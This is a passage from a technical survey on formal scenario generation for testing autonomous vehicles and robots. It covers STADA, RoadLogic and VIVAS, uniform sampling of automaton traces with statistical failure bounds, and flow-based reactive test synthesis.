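STADA covered more than twice as much as the best baseline on the finest criterion and 75 percent more on the coarsest. It passed that baseline's final $cov_1$ score after 10 to 12 runs, about a sixth as many simulations as the baseline used.

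The totals are small, however, and one of the nine preconditions is a relaxed version that Saha and colleagues added after every method had failed on the original. Without it, the lead on the coarsest criterion shrinks to six preconditions against four, or 50 percent, while the lead on the finest stays above a factor of two. ScenicNL was also a weak baseline, since it used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 with one attempt per rule and produced code that compiled for only three of the eight rules. Newer models write formal descriptions more reliably. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models of October 2026 drafted traffic scenarios in a different formal language, and only 61 of 698 first drafts failed to run at all.

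No method covered one precondition, which requires two vehicles to be away from an intersection at one time step and both at it at the next. CARLA ran at 20 steps per second, so both vehicles would have to arrive within the same twentieth of a second. When Saha and colleagues replaced "next" with "eventually", only STADA covered the revised precondition. In its closest cases, the two vehicles went from both being away to both being at the intersection within 0.15 seconds for one controller and 0.40 seconds for the other. The original formula was probably at fault, since legislators did not intend the rule to depend on a twentieth of a second.

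The other uncovered precondition requires the car to use the opposing lane to overtake a vehicle. STADA generated routes through that lane, but the controllers did not follow them because they had not been trained to overtake this way. They normally stay behind a slower vehicle. STADA did get both controllers past a bicycle in their own lane, which no baseline did.

Saha and colleagues report how often each situation arose, but not how often the controllers then broke the rule. Their experiment therefore evaluates the generator and gives little evidence of how safe the two controllers are.

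### RoadLogic: planning a manoeuvre on a grid

RoadLogic takes its input in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a standard language for describing what should happen on the road without specifying how. In the overtaking example from Bartocci and colleagues, car 1 starts 10 to 20 metres behind car 2 in the same lane, moves to a lane on its left, gets 1 to 10 metres ahead, and finishes 5 to 10 metres ahead in the same lane as car 2. This description contains no safety rule, so to test the bicycle rule with RoadLogic, an engineer would describe the overtaking in this language and add a separate oracle to check the safe distance.

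RoadLogic turns the description into a symbolic automaton, as SCSL does. Each driving phase has three states, with the phase's starting condition on the transition into the middle state and its final condition on the transition out. RoadLogic joins consecutive phases end to end and turns alternatives into branches. For parallel phases, it forms the product of their automata, in which each state is a pair of states, one from each automaton.

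RoadLogic then searches for a plan with answer set programming, a kind of logic programming. The programmer states facts, rules and prohibitions, and a solver looks for a set of statements consistent with all of them. RoadLogic represents the road as a grid with cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time advances in fixed steps of, for example, one second. At each step the solver chooses a change of speed for each car and whether it moves one lane to the side. Rules forbid collisions, lane changes in consecutive steps, and stopping once the scenario has begun. The automaton's conditions become goals that the plan must reach in order. The solver starts with a short plan and adds one step at a time until the plan can reach every goal.

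Car 1 and car 2 now each have a list of cells to pass through. FrenetiX, a motion planner, turns the cells into smooth trajectories within CommonRoad, a simulation framework for motion-planning research. It generates many candidate trajectories, rejects those that are unsafe or physically impossible, and picks the one that scores best on risk, comfort and distance from the route combined. FrenetiX normally plans towards a single goal, so Bartocci and colleagues modified it to take on a new goal after reaching each intermediate one. Finally, a monitor made from the automaton checks whether the recorded run matches the description. If it does not, RoadLogic rejects the run and makes a new plan.

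Bartocci and colleagues evaluated RoadLogic on seven descriptions: following a car, four variants of overtaking, changing lane, and avoiding a parked car. They let the solver choose all the details and generated ten runs for each description. All 70 runs matched their descriptions. Most took minutes, and the simulation usually took longer than the planning. But the solver was the bottleneck in the overtaking variant where the slower car has to keep its lane, because that variant needs a longer plan with two lane changes.

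However, the ten runs for one description were nearly alike, because the solver searches depth-first and typically makes a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. To vary the runs more, Bartocci and colleagues drew parameters such as the initial distances at random, solved a new planning problem for each draw, and generated 50 scenarios per description. The runs became much more varied, but some no longer matched their descriptions and others timed out, especially in the variant that had already been slow.

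They measured variety by the grid cells the cars occupied during a run. The similarity of two runs is the number of cells both used, divided by the number at least one used. The measure ignores time, so a gentle overtaking manoeuvre and a dangerously fast one over the same cells have a similarity of 1, although a tester would want both.

One run matched the description of overtaking but was not an overtaking manoeuvre in the usual sense. Car 1 moved from the middle lane to the left lane and got ahead, and then car 2 moved into the left lane behind it. The run qualified because the description requires only that the two cars finish in the same lane, with car 1 in front. The monitor could not detect the problem because it came from the same automaton as the plan. Bartocci and colleagues found the problem by looking at the run, and showed that adding a constraint that keeps car 2 in its lane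 rules out such a run.

### VIVAS: a counterexample as a test

A model checker tries to determine whether every possible run of a model satisfies a formula. If some run does not, the checker returns one as a counterexample. Engineers normally use model checkers to find errors in a design. To generate tests, they instead check the claim that the situation they want never occurs. A counterexample is then a run in which it does occur, which they can use as a test scenario.

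For the hospital robot, the claim would be that an open door never comes directly after a person in the corridor, $\neg F(\mathit{person} \land X\,\mathit{open})$. Given the corridor automaton, a model checker would return "person, open", the one scenario that exposed the robot's fault. The tester has to name the situation but not work out how to reach it. This saves no work in the corridor, but it saves a lot when three cars have to accelerate, brake and change lanes for ten seconds to arrive in the right places.

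VIVAS, a framework for testing autonomous space systems funded by the European Space Agency, uses this method. *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and colleagues, 2023) first applied it to driving. The paper's model has three cars on a three-lane highway and advances in one-second steps. The car in the middle represents the system under test. It keeps to its lane at 5 metres per second and brakes as hard as possible if it would otherwise soon hit the car ahead. The other two can accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within physical limits, but no two cars in the same lane may come within 7 metres of each other.

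The situations come from a grid of three by three cells with the system under test in the centre. An abstract scenario states which cells the other two cars occupy at one moment and which they occupy later. If $A$ is the first arrangement and $B$ the second, VIVAS gives the model checker nuXmv the claim

$$\neg F(A \land X\,F\,B),$$

that $A$ never occurs with $B$ after it. With eight free cells, two cars and two moments, there are $8^4$ = 4,096 combinations. Goyal and colleagues selected 144 of them, partly by leaving out mirror images, and the checker found a counterexample for each, in under ten seconds on average.

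To run a counterexample in CARLA, VIVAS turns each step into an instruction for one of the other cars, such as "drive 2.6 metres at 3 metres per second", "change to the left lane" or "stand still for one second". The system under test receives only a starting point and, in the later experiments, a destination 200 metres straight ahead. After the run, a monitor translates the positions back into grid cells and checks whether the planned arrangements occurred in the planned order and whether the tested car satisfied the safety property, which here is that it never hits a car in front. The test fails if the car crashes in the planned situation. A crash in some other situation is still worth reporting, but it may also be a sign that the model is too crude.

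The 2023 study tested Interfuser in clear weather. Each abstract scenario ran three times, with the other cars starting 3.5 metres behind Interfuser, level with it or 3.5 metres ahead. The 432 runs took about 22 hours. Of the 144 scenarios, 81 played out as planned at least once, and 25 had at least one run that followed the plan and ended in a front collision. In one of these, the two other cars moved in front of Interfuser and then slowly left its lane. Interfuser hit one of them before that car had finished moving over, with the throttle at 75 percent and no braking for more than two seconds before the impact. Interfuser seems to have estimated the other car's position incorrectly.

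*System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) extended the experiment to four learned controllers and four kinds of weather. Each of the 144 scenarios now ran twelve times, for 1,728 runs per controller. The table sorts the runs by the monitor's two outputs, using the paper's totals.

| Controller | As planned, no front crash | As planned, front crash | Not as planned, no front crash | Not as planned, front crash | Scenarios realised at least once |
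|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 735 | 81 | 740 | 172 | 90 |
| TCP | 234 | 1 | 1,475 | 18 | 64 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 525 | 85 | 975 | 143 | 86 |
| LAV | 213 | 18 | 1,293 | 204 | 35 |

Even for Interfuser, fewer than half of the runs followed the plan. Its total of 90 realised scenarios is also generous, because a scenario counts as realised if at least one of its twelve runs followed the plan.

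TCP had by far the fewest crashes, 19 in total, but it stopped whenever another car came alongside in the next lane, and it failed to reach its destination in 1,020 runs. A test that checked only for collisions would rank TCP first, although it could hardly drive on a highway. VIVAS avoids this mistake by also checking the property $F\,\mathit{goal}$, which requires the car to arrive eventually.

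Interfuser had 172 crashes in runs that did not follow the plan, more than two thirds of its total. These crashes do not count towards coverage, and a tester who looked only at the planned scenarios would miss them. Some crashes, in both planned and unplanned situations, may have been unavoidable. Most of Interfuser's crashes occurred when the other cars started 4 metres behind and cut in closely, and VIVAS does not check whether a good driver could have prevented them. Zeng and colleagues do check this. In each of the 284 valid scenarios from their main experiment, a car that kept to its course until the danger was visible and then braked in its lane avoided a collision.

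### Where planned scenarios are lost

VIVAS loses almost no scenarios during planning. In the extended study, two of the 144 scenarios exceeded the checker's limit of 1,000 seconds, and both were ready within 1,300 seconds. The losses occur in the simulator, and Goyal and colleagues give two main causes. The first is that the speed of the system under test varied by up to 1 metre per second around the constant value in the model, while the other cars drove fixed distances along the road regardless of its position. Over ten seconds, a difference of 1 metre per second adds up to 10 metres, enough to put a car in the wrong cell. This happened even though the monitor extended each cell by 3 metres at both ends.

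The model's physics also differ from CARLA's. Cars in the model accelerate at up to 5.6 metres per second squared and brake at up to 4.6, values that Goyal and colleagues took roughly from the literature, but some cars in CARLA reached 12 and 15 respectively. A lane change takes one step in the model, where lanes have no width, but 12 metres of road in CARLA. In some runs the two other cars crashed into each other while changing lanes. More accurate values in the model would prevent some of these losses, but not those caused by a controller that drives differently each time.

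Six of STADA's 21 graphs, including the one for the relaxed rule, described physically impossible situations that the check for contradictions did not catch. STADA made four runs for each graph, so 24 of the 80 runs could not succeed. The other unsuccessful runs failed because the required timing was too exact or because the controller did not follow its route. STADA handles small variations in speed better than VIVAS because its vehicles adjust to the system under test during the run. Its conditions are also less strict. "Eventually in front of the bicycle" can be met anywhere on the route, while VIVAS needs two cars in particular cells at the same moment.

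RoadLogic loses scenarios when the solver runs out of time or the trajectories do not match the plan. It avoids the problem that lost VIVAS the most scenarios, because FrenetiX steers every car, including the overtaking one, towards the goals in the plan. Its success in all 70 runs therefore cannot be compared with the 90 out of 144 for Interfuser. If a learned controller drove car 1 and tended to stay behind car 2, as the controllers in STADA's experiment did, RoadLogic would probably lose its overtaking scenarios too.

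A generator that controls every car can plan all the paths in advance, but the path of a system under test is complete only when the run ends. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) describes a generator whose scenarios all comply with their descriptions by construction. This guarantee covers only the scenario as generated, and the car may still leave its assigned path during the simulation to avoid a danger.

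The plan can also fail because the cars react to each other. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) tests a generator on 80 descriptions, and a program checks after each run whether the intended route, interaction and trigger condition occurred. In one scenario, a car should turn off the road when the system under test is 50 metres behind it. If the car follows a fixed plan, it turns while the system under test is still far away. If the generator replans during the run, the car waits and turns at the right distance. This wait is longer than a plan made beforehand would predict, because the system under test slows down in response to the car ahead.

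A generator that does not replan can instead repeat the run with different starting conditions. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a closed-loop method with OSC2Runner, which works this way. If the other car was too far away in one attempt, OSC2Runner starts it closer in the next. The paper counts a scenario as realised only if all three of its scenes occur. In a cut-in, the other car must start in the adjacent lane, enter the lane of the system under test in front of that system and within a metre of it, and then complete the move between 0.5 and 10 metres ahead. OSC2Runner needed more attempts than the closed-loop method and still did not reliably produce all three scenes.

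Zeng and colleagues generate paths for both an attacking car and the car under attack, using the second path as evidence that a safe response exists. They found that if one optimisation can move both cars to satisfy all the conditions, the condition that keeps the second car safe can also push the attacker away, so the dangerous cut-in disappears before any controller is tested on it. They therefore let each condition move only one car. They first compute the attack against a car that has not reacted, then compute the reaction with the attack fixed. On 400 cases of cutting in and sudden braking, this produced a valid scenario 71 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent when the conditions could move either car.

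## How can scenarios be drawn fairly from all those an automaton allows?

STADA and VIVAS produce situations that a tester has singled out, so their results are weak evidence about the rest. A tester who wants to know about all the scenarios a model allows, but cannot run them all, can run a random sample. The tester can draw conclusions about the whole set only if they know how likely each scenario was to be chosen, and the easiest way to draw paths from an automaton makes some scenarios much more likely to be chosen than others.

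### Why a random walk is unfair

The easy way is a random walk, which starts in the initial state and chooses among the permitted events with equal probability at each step. In the corridor-and-door automaton, each corridor condition has probability 1/3, and "open" and "closed" then have probability 1/2 each, so "person, open" has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. "Person" followed by a three-step wait has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24, because "closed" must occur three times in a row, after which the door has to open. These probabilities differ only because of how the engineer drew the model. The flow graph of the same twelve scenarios has a separate node for each length of wait, and a random walk through it gives every scenario probability 1/12.

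Chakraborty, Shrotri and Vardi (2020), in *On Uniformly Sampling Traces of a Transition System (Extended Version)*, give an example from digital circuit testing in which a small circuit has seven possible four-step runs. A random walk produces two of them with probability 1/16 each, three with 1/8 each and two with 1/4 each. They add that no choice of fixed probabilities for the branches at each state would make all seven runs equally likely.

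This bias can reverse the conclusion of a test. In *Uniform Sampling for Timed Automata with Application to Language Inclusion Measurement*, Barbot, Basset and colleagues modelled two machines that break down and are repaired, and estimated how many of the model's runs have a certain property. They drew 100,000 runs from a simpler automaton that also allows runs the model forbids, and discarded the forbidden ones. In the largest version, a random walk left about 10,000 valid runs, all of which had the property. Nearly uniform sampling left only 29 valid runs, of which one had it. That sample is small, but its 28 counterexamples refute the idea that the property always holds. Nearly uniform sampling took more than two hours of simulation, compared with about a minute for the random walk.

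### Counting what lies behind each branch

The remedy is to choose each branch in proportion to the number of scenarios that lie behind it. Let $N(q)$ be the number of ways to complete a scenario from state $q$. At the end of a scenario $N = 1$, and everywhere else

$$N(q) = \sum_{u} N(\delta(q,u)),$$

where the sum runs over the events $u$ permitted in $q$. The sampler then takes event $u$ with probability $N(\delta(q,u))/N(q)$. Working backwards from the open door gives these values:

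| State | Completions | Chance of "open" | Chance of "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_4$ | 1 | 1 | – |
| $q_3$ | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $q_2$ | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $q_1$ | 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The entrance $q_0$ has 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 completions. "Person" with a two-step wait now has probability 4/12 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, and so does every other scenario. The probabilities are always equal because each fraction's numerator cancels the next one's denominator, leaving one divided by the total number of completions.

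If the automaton has a loop, the tester has to fix a length, and the count needs a second argument, the number of steps $k$ still to come:

$$N(q,0) = 1, \qquad N(q,k) = \sum_{u} N(\delta(q,u),\,k-1).$$

Fixed probabilities fail for the circuit because one of its states has a loop, and the probability of staying in that loop has to change with the number of steps left. A uniform sampler must stay with probability 3/4 when three steps remain, 2/3 when two remain and 1/2 at the last step.

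The counts also let a program number the scenarios. Suppose the twelve are numbered from 0 to 11, with "clear" before "person" before "trolley" and "open" before "closed". Scenario 6 must begin with "person", which covers numbers 4 to 7, and is number 2 in that block, counting from 0. Only number 0 in the block continues with "open", so the door is closed in scenario 6. The same reasoning gives "closed" again and then "open". The program can therefore draw a random number and convert it into a scenario without listing the others. It can avoid repeats by going through the numbers in shuffled order, and use many computers by giving each a separate range.

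Uniform sampling gives equal probability to each scenario that the model distinguishes. If the engineer replaced "person" with "adult" and "child", there would be sixteen scenarios, and somebody would be in the corridor in half of them instead of a third. Fairness therefore depends partly on which labels the engineer chooses, and no sampling method can correct for that choice.

### Combining monitors into a scenario generator

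*Any-horizon uniform random sampling and enumeration of constrained scenarios* (Mancini, Melatti and Tronci, 2021) turns this into a tool for testing controllers in simulation, adapting the counting and numbering from a 1977 paper by Herbert Wilf. The engineer writes each constraint as a monitor, a finite automaton with no transition for any input that would break the constraint. Unlike the monitors in earlier sections, which check the behaviour of the system under test, these restrict the inputs the test can give it. For a spacecraft's autopilot, each steering jet might have a monitor that requires its faults to end within a certain number of steps, while another monitor allows at most $k$ jets to be out of action at once.

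To combine monitors, the tool forms their product, as RoadLogic does for parallel phases, and an input is legal only if every monitor permits it. This can create dead ends. Suppose a tester adds a constraint to the corridor model that a trolley always means a four-step wait, although the door never stays closed for more than three steps. A random walk would pick "trolley" a third of the time and then get stuck after the third "closed", where no event is legal.

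The tool removes dead ends before it draws any scenarios. It marks every state as safe, then repeatedly unmarks states that have no legal input leading to a safe state, until nothing changes. The remaining automaton is the scenario generator. It keeps every endless scenario that satisfies all the constraints, and any partial scenario in it can continue forever. Mancini and colleagues need this because their controllers run without end, so each test is the opening stretch of an endless scenario. In the corridor, where scenarios end, the corresponding rule keeps the states from which the open door is still reachable, and it removes "trolley" at the first step.

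Monitors that share no inputs don't need to be combined into one automaton. The total number of scenarios is the product of their separate counts, and the program pairs a scenario from one with a scenario from the other. *Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* likewise combines draws from separate modules without building the global model.

Mancini and colleagues tried the tool on three systems, with several sets of constraints for each:

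| System | What the scenarios vary | Possible inputs per step | Time to build the generator | Steps per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel control of a petrol engine | sensor faults | 6 | 0.1 to 8 s | 50 to 400 |
| Voltage converter | input voltage and load | 5 to 25 | 0.1 to 37 s | 50 to 400 |
| Autopilot of the Apollo lunar module | rotation commands, jet faults, sensor noise | 27 to 1,769,472 | 0.4 to 837 s | 50 to 200 |

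For the autopilot, the number of scenarios can have hundreds of digits, but drawing one typically takes a tiny fraction of a second. Building even the slowest generator took less time than running 50 simulations of the autopilot, which take about 20 seconds each.

In one of the fuel-control models, 91 percent of the sequences that the monitors allow up to a given length cannot continue forever. Mancini and colleagues take this as the share of draws that a random walk might have to discard. The true share could be higher or lower, because a random walk draws some sequences more often than others. The experiments measure only the generator, not how many faults uniform sampling would find in the three controllers.

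Sampling speed depends on the number of states, which can multiply when monitors share inputs. Chakraborty and colleagues work with circuits whose $n$ memory cells give $2^n$ states, too many to list, and they expect no algorithm to be efficient on all of them. Neurohr and colleagues similarly note that, for abstract scenarios in general, the logic and the available solvers limit what a program can sample. The tool also needs a finite list of inputs, so the engineer has to round continuous quantities such as voltage to a few levels. It fixes the inputs before the run, which suits sensor faults and noise better than pedestrians and other cars, because those react to the system under test.

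### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose a controller passes 300 scenarios drawn independently and uniformly. If it failed in a share $p$ of all allowed scenarios, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p$ = 1 percent, this is 4.9 percent. So the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the controller fails in at most about 1 percent of the allowed scenarios. As a rule of thumb, $n$ runs without a failure give a bound of $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs.

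This calculation does not depend on the number of allowed scenarios, so it is practical for enormous models. But 1 percent of $10^{80}$ scenarios is still $10^{78}$ scenarios in which the controller may fail.

Uniform sampling is also not always the quickest way to find a fault. The corridor robot that never detects people fails only in "person, open", which the biased random walk draws twice as often as the uniform sampler. A fault that appeared only after a person and a three-step wait would be half as likely to turn up in the random walk as under uniform sampling. Since the tester does not know where the fault is, the main advantage of uniform sampling is the bound.

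Statistical model checking uses random runs to estimate the probability that a system satisfies a formal property. *AS2FM* (2025) applies it to an assembly robot that should react correctly when a block falls from its gripper. The tool estimated that the robot's model satisfied this requirement with probability 0.499. Such tools can export the sampled runs so that an engineer can look for the cause of failures. After a repair, the estimate was 1, though failures too rare to appear in the sample could remain.

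Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, found that many tools for this purpose are wrong more often than they claim. When the user sets the number of runs, five of eight tools use a sound method by default. When the user sets the precision instead, only two of ten do. The usual culprit is the textbook confidence interval,

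$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of failures and $z$ depends on the confidence level. After 300 clean runs $\hat p = 0$, so the interval shrinks to a single point and the failing share appears to be exactly zero. It would do the same after ten runs.

Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. To estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for the sound method that most tools use. After 300 runs without a failure, its upper limit is 1.2 percent, slightly above the earlier bound because it splits the 5 percent risk of error between overestimates and underestimates. Budde and colleagues also warn against checking the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough, because the 95 percent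 confidence is then no longer guaranteed.

The scenarios must also be drawn independently of the controller's development. An engineer who repairs a fault and repeats the same 300 scenarios learns whether the repair worked, but gets no new bound on the failure rate. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) therefore uses new scenarios after each round of training. Its program trains a neural network to control a simulated walking robot, tests it on random scenarios, adds any failures to the training set and starts again. It stops when a network passes well over 1,000 random scenarios in a row, which gives 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of scenarios lead to a failure. In the same safety test, 19 of 25 ready-made learned controllers failed.

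### From the share of scenarios to the failure rate in use

The 1 percent bound applies when all scenarios are equally likely, so it does not bound the failure rate in use, where some scenarios are more common than others. The corridor robot fails in one of twelve scenarios, or 8.3 percent. Suppose that during the day a person is in the corridor 15 percent of the time and the door is open on arrival 70 percent of the time, independently of each other. The robot then fails on 10.5 percent of its trips. If a person is there only 1 percent of the time at night, the same robot with the same list of scenarios fails on 0.7 percent of its trips.

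The sampler can take such frequencies into account. Chakraborty and colleagues give each transition a weight and define the weight of a scenario as the product of the weights along it. The recurrence then adds up weights instead of counting:

$$W(q) = \sum_{u} w(q,u)\,W(\delta(q,u)).$$

If the weights are the real probabilities of the events and there are no dead ends, $W$ is 1 everywhere and the method is a random walk that follows those probabilities. The sum becomes useful when the tester adds constraints, such as drawing only scenarios that include a person while keeping the natural proportions among them. Multiplying weights assumes that the probability of an event depends only on the current state, so the engineer may need to add states that record earlier events.

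The results represent real operation only if the weights are realistic. In *On Optimizing Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems via Statistical Model Checking*, Picchiami tests the Apollo autopilot with sensor faults that arrive every 4 seconds and last 1 second on average. Real sensors presumably fail far less often, so the average error from these runs describes behaviour under stress rather than on a typical flight. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) states that its statistical bounds for a learned controller apply only under the distribution of starting states from which it draws its tests.

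With realistic weights, most runs are uneventful. At natural night-time frequencies, only one run in a hundred includes a person. Importance sampling draws critical events more often, then corrects for this by counting each run in proportion to the scenario's real probability divided by its probability in the sample. A uniform draw of "person, open" at night would count 0.007 ÷ (1/12) = 0.084 times. *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2024) cites work that used importance sampling to speed up the evaluation of automated driving. With long scenarios, however, these ratios can differ so widely that a handful of runs determine the whole estimate.

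Without the correction, the share of failures does not measure how often the controller would fail in use. Maqbool and Roßmann (2023), in *Finding Needles in Haystack*, train a generator to produce motorway cut-ins in which the two vehicles come within a second of colliding. A high share of dangerous runs shows that the generator works, but the share would be just as high if such cut-ins almost never happened on real roads.

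### Running every scenario up to a fixed length

If there are few enough scenarios, the tester can run each one exactly once. For the corridor this takes twelve runs and leaves no statistical uncertainty about the model's scenarios. *Any-horizon uniform random sampling* supports this by numbering the scenarios, and a tester can start with short scenarios and increase the length as time allows. Even a complete set of 50-step scenarios will miss a fault that takes 60 steps to develop.

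The order matters if the tester might have to stop early. *Anytime system level verification via parallel random exhaustive hardware in the loop* (2015) runs all the scenarios in random order and at every moment gives an upper bound on the probability that an error remains in one not yet simulated. If exactly one of the corridor's twelve scenarios fails, the chance that a random order leaves it among the last three is 3/12, so the first nine runs would miss it a quarter of the time, while all twelve would be certain to find it. Checking whether any failure exists is a much stronger aim than bounding the share of scenarios that fail, and it takes correspondingly more runs. If one scenario in a million fails, 300 runs still have a 99.97 percent chance of missing it.

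Exhaustive testing also assumes that one run is enough to show whether the controller passes a scenario. This is reasonable when the simulator and the controller are deterministic and the scenario fixes every value. But if "person" leaves the person's distance open, or the controller drives a little differently each time, as the cars in the VIVAS experiments did, a scenario that passed once may fail next time. The bound from 300 independent draws handles this variation better, provided that each run draws the open values and random effects afresh, because $p$ then becomes the probability that a random run of a random scenario fails.

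## How can a test steer a robot that chooses its own route?

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a delivery robot recharges before its battery runs out. The tester writes a scenario in which the robot takes a long route and arrives with little charge left. In the simulator, the robot finds a shorter route and delivers its parcel with the battery half full, so the run doesn't show how it handles a low battery.

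A test script can control the robot's surroundings but not its decisions, so a more detailed script would not help. *Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Graebener, Badithela and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests built from a model checker's counterexamples are inconclusive if the system under test deviates from the expected run. This happened in more than half of the VIVAS runs.

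The tester can, however, close doors. If the short way is shut, a robot trying to reach its goal has to go the long way. A group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) has turned this idea into a method for computing which passages to close and when. The robot must then enter the situation of interest before it can reach its goal, but it always has some way to get there. The test is reactive because the closures depend on what the robot does.

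### Two objectives, one of them hidden

Each test has two formulas. The system objective describes what the robot should achieve, and the robot's controller receives it. The test objective describes what the tester wants to observe, and the controller does not receive it. In one of the Caltech experiments, a four-legged robot on a grid has to reach a goal without running out of fuel, so the system objective is

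$$F\,\mathit{goal} \land G\,\neg(\mathit{fuel} = 0).$$

The test objective is $F(y < 4 \land \mathit{fuel} < 2)$, which means that at some point the robot is in the lowest three rows with less than two units of fuel.

A test objective lists places or conditions that the robot must reach, in any order or a fixed one. The system objective can also include things to avoid and reactions, such as "after picking up a sample, eventually drop it off". To test a reaction, the tester adds its precondition (in this example, picking up a sample) to the test objective. The method can bring about this precondition even when it depends on where the robot goes.

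Programs that compute strategies from temporal logic usually assume that the other agent either fully cooperates or fully opposes them. Graebener and colleagues call their setting semi-cooperative because a well-designed robot cooperates in reaching its own goal but has no reason to help with a test objective that its controller never received. In the worst case, the robot avoids the test situation whenever it can.

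### Why fixed obstacles are not enough

The first version of the method used only fixed obstacles. The parking test in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars, inspired Badithela and Murray's *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (2021). The organisers had placed barriers and parked cars so that a car had to reverse and pull in several times to fit into the space. Badithela and Murray wanted a program to find such placements. They represented the robot's states as nodes and its possible moves as edges, and removed edges until every route to the goal passed through a given sequence of waypoints.

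Badithela, Graebener and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Reactive Test Environments for Autonomous Systems*, give an example that shows the weakness of fixed obstacles. A robot starts in the middle of a corridor and may leave at either end, and the tester wants it to visit two marked cells first. With five cells, the corridor could look like this:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
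|---|---|---|---|---|
| exit | left mark | start | right mark | exit |

If a barrier closes the left exit for the whole test, the robot can go right and leave without visiting the left mark. If barriers close both exits, it cannot leave. The tester has to wait until the robot chooses a direction, then keep the exit on that side closed until the robot has visited the other mark.

### A graph of all possible runs

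To decide whether to close an exit, the tester needs to know which marks the robot has visited. An automaton can track this. The test objective gives an automaton with four states (no mark, left only, right only, both), and the system objective gives one with two (still inside, out). The Caltech method forms the product of the two automata. Each state of the product records the part of the run's history that matters for the test. The method then combines the product with the graph of the robot's moves.

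The result is the virtual product graph. Each node is a pair of a position and a history, and each edge is a move that the robot can make, together with the resulting change in the history. Every possible run is a path through this graph. For the five-cell corridor, it has 12 nodes and 16 edges. The nodes that matter most fall into three sets:

- the source $S$, where the robot is in cell 3 and has visited no mark;
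- the intermediate nodes $I$, where it has visited both marks and is still inside (in cell 2, 3 or 4);
- the target nodes $T$, where it is at an exit, whatever it has visited.

A path from $S$ to $T$ that avoids $I$, such as 3, 2, 1, is a bypass. A robot that takes a bypass reaches its goal without doing what the tester wanted to see. The task is therefore to cut edges until no bypass is left, while keeping at least one path from $S$ through $I$ to $T$.

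### Choosing the cuts

The method treats the graph as a network of pipes, each of which can carry one unit of flow. The greatest possible flow from $S$ to $T$ then equals the number of routes that share no edge. For each edge $e$, let $d_e$ be 1 if the tester cuts the edge and 0 otherwise, and let $f_e$ be the flow through it. If $F$ is the total flow out of $S$ and $|E|$ is the number of edges, the program solves

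$$\max\; F - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} d_e$$

under four groups of constraints:

- **Flow.** Each $f_e$ lies between 0 and 1, and as much flow enters a node as leaves it, except at $S$ and $T$.
- **Cuts.** For every edge, $d_e + f_e \le 1$, so a cut edge carries no flow.
- **No bypass.** Every node $v$ outside $I$ has a number $\mu_v$ between 0 and 1, with $\mu_S - \mu_T \ge 1$. For every edge from $u$ to $v$ that does not touch $I$, $d_{(u,v)} \ge \mu_u - \mu_v$.
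- **A visible way out.** Whatever has happened so far, the robot must still see an open route to its goal.

The no-bypass constraints work because $\mu$ has to fall from 1 at the source to 0 at the target. Along any path that avoids $I$, the $d_e$ must therefore sum to at least 1, so at least one edge on the path must be cut. The optimization problem is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi, which the Caltech group used, handle many such programs well.

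In the corridor, the best solution has two cuts:

| Marks visited | Closed move | Open route to an exit |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | either direction |
| left only | cell 2 → cell 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| right only | cell 4 → cell 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| both | none | either direction |

Two separate routes remain, 3-2-3-4-5 and 3-4-3-2-1, so $F = 2$ and the objective is $2 - 2/16 = 1.875$. The tester could instead close the move from cell 3 to cell 4 at the start and the left exit after the robot visits the left mark. This also takes two cuts, and every successful run would still visit both marks, but only one route would remain, so the objective would drop to 0.875.

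The optimal test is least restrictive in the sense that it keeps the largest possible number of routes that share no edge and, among the tests that do so, has the fewest cuts. Saving cuts can never outweigh losing a route, because $F$ is a whole number and the penalty for cuts is a fraction. The measure is rough, because $F$ is at most 1 whenever the robot's starting cell has only one way out, however many choices come later.

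Robots need this freedom because the test is meant to show whether they make good decisions. For the same reason, the method does not block unsafe moves. *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis*, the Caltech thesis chapter that describes the method most fully, concludes that a failed test is the fault of the system's design, because a correct robot could have passed.

### What the robot can see

The constraint on visible routes matters because the robot does not know that a closed door may open later. In one of Badithela and Murray's examples, the second waypoint, the first waypoint and the goal lie in a row, in that order. A robot at the first waypoint can go straight to the goal, and a fixed barrier that prevented this would cut off the goal permanently. They concluded that the example needs a reactive test. The obvious one is a door to the goal that opens once the robot has visited the second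 waypoint. The 2024 version of the method would reject this test too, because the robot would find its only route to the goal closed and could reasonably give up.

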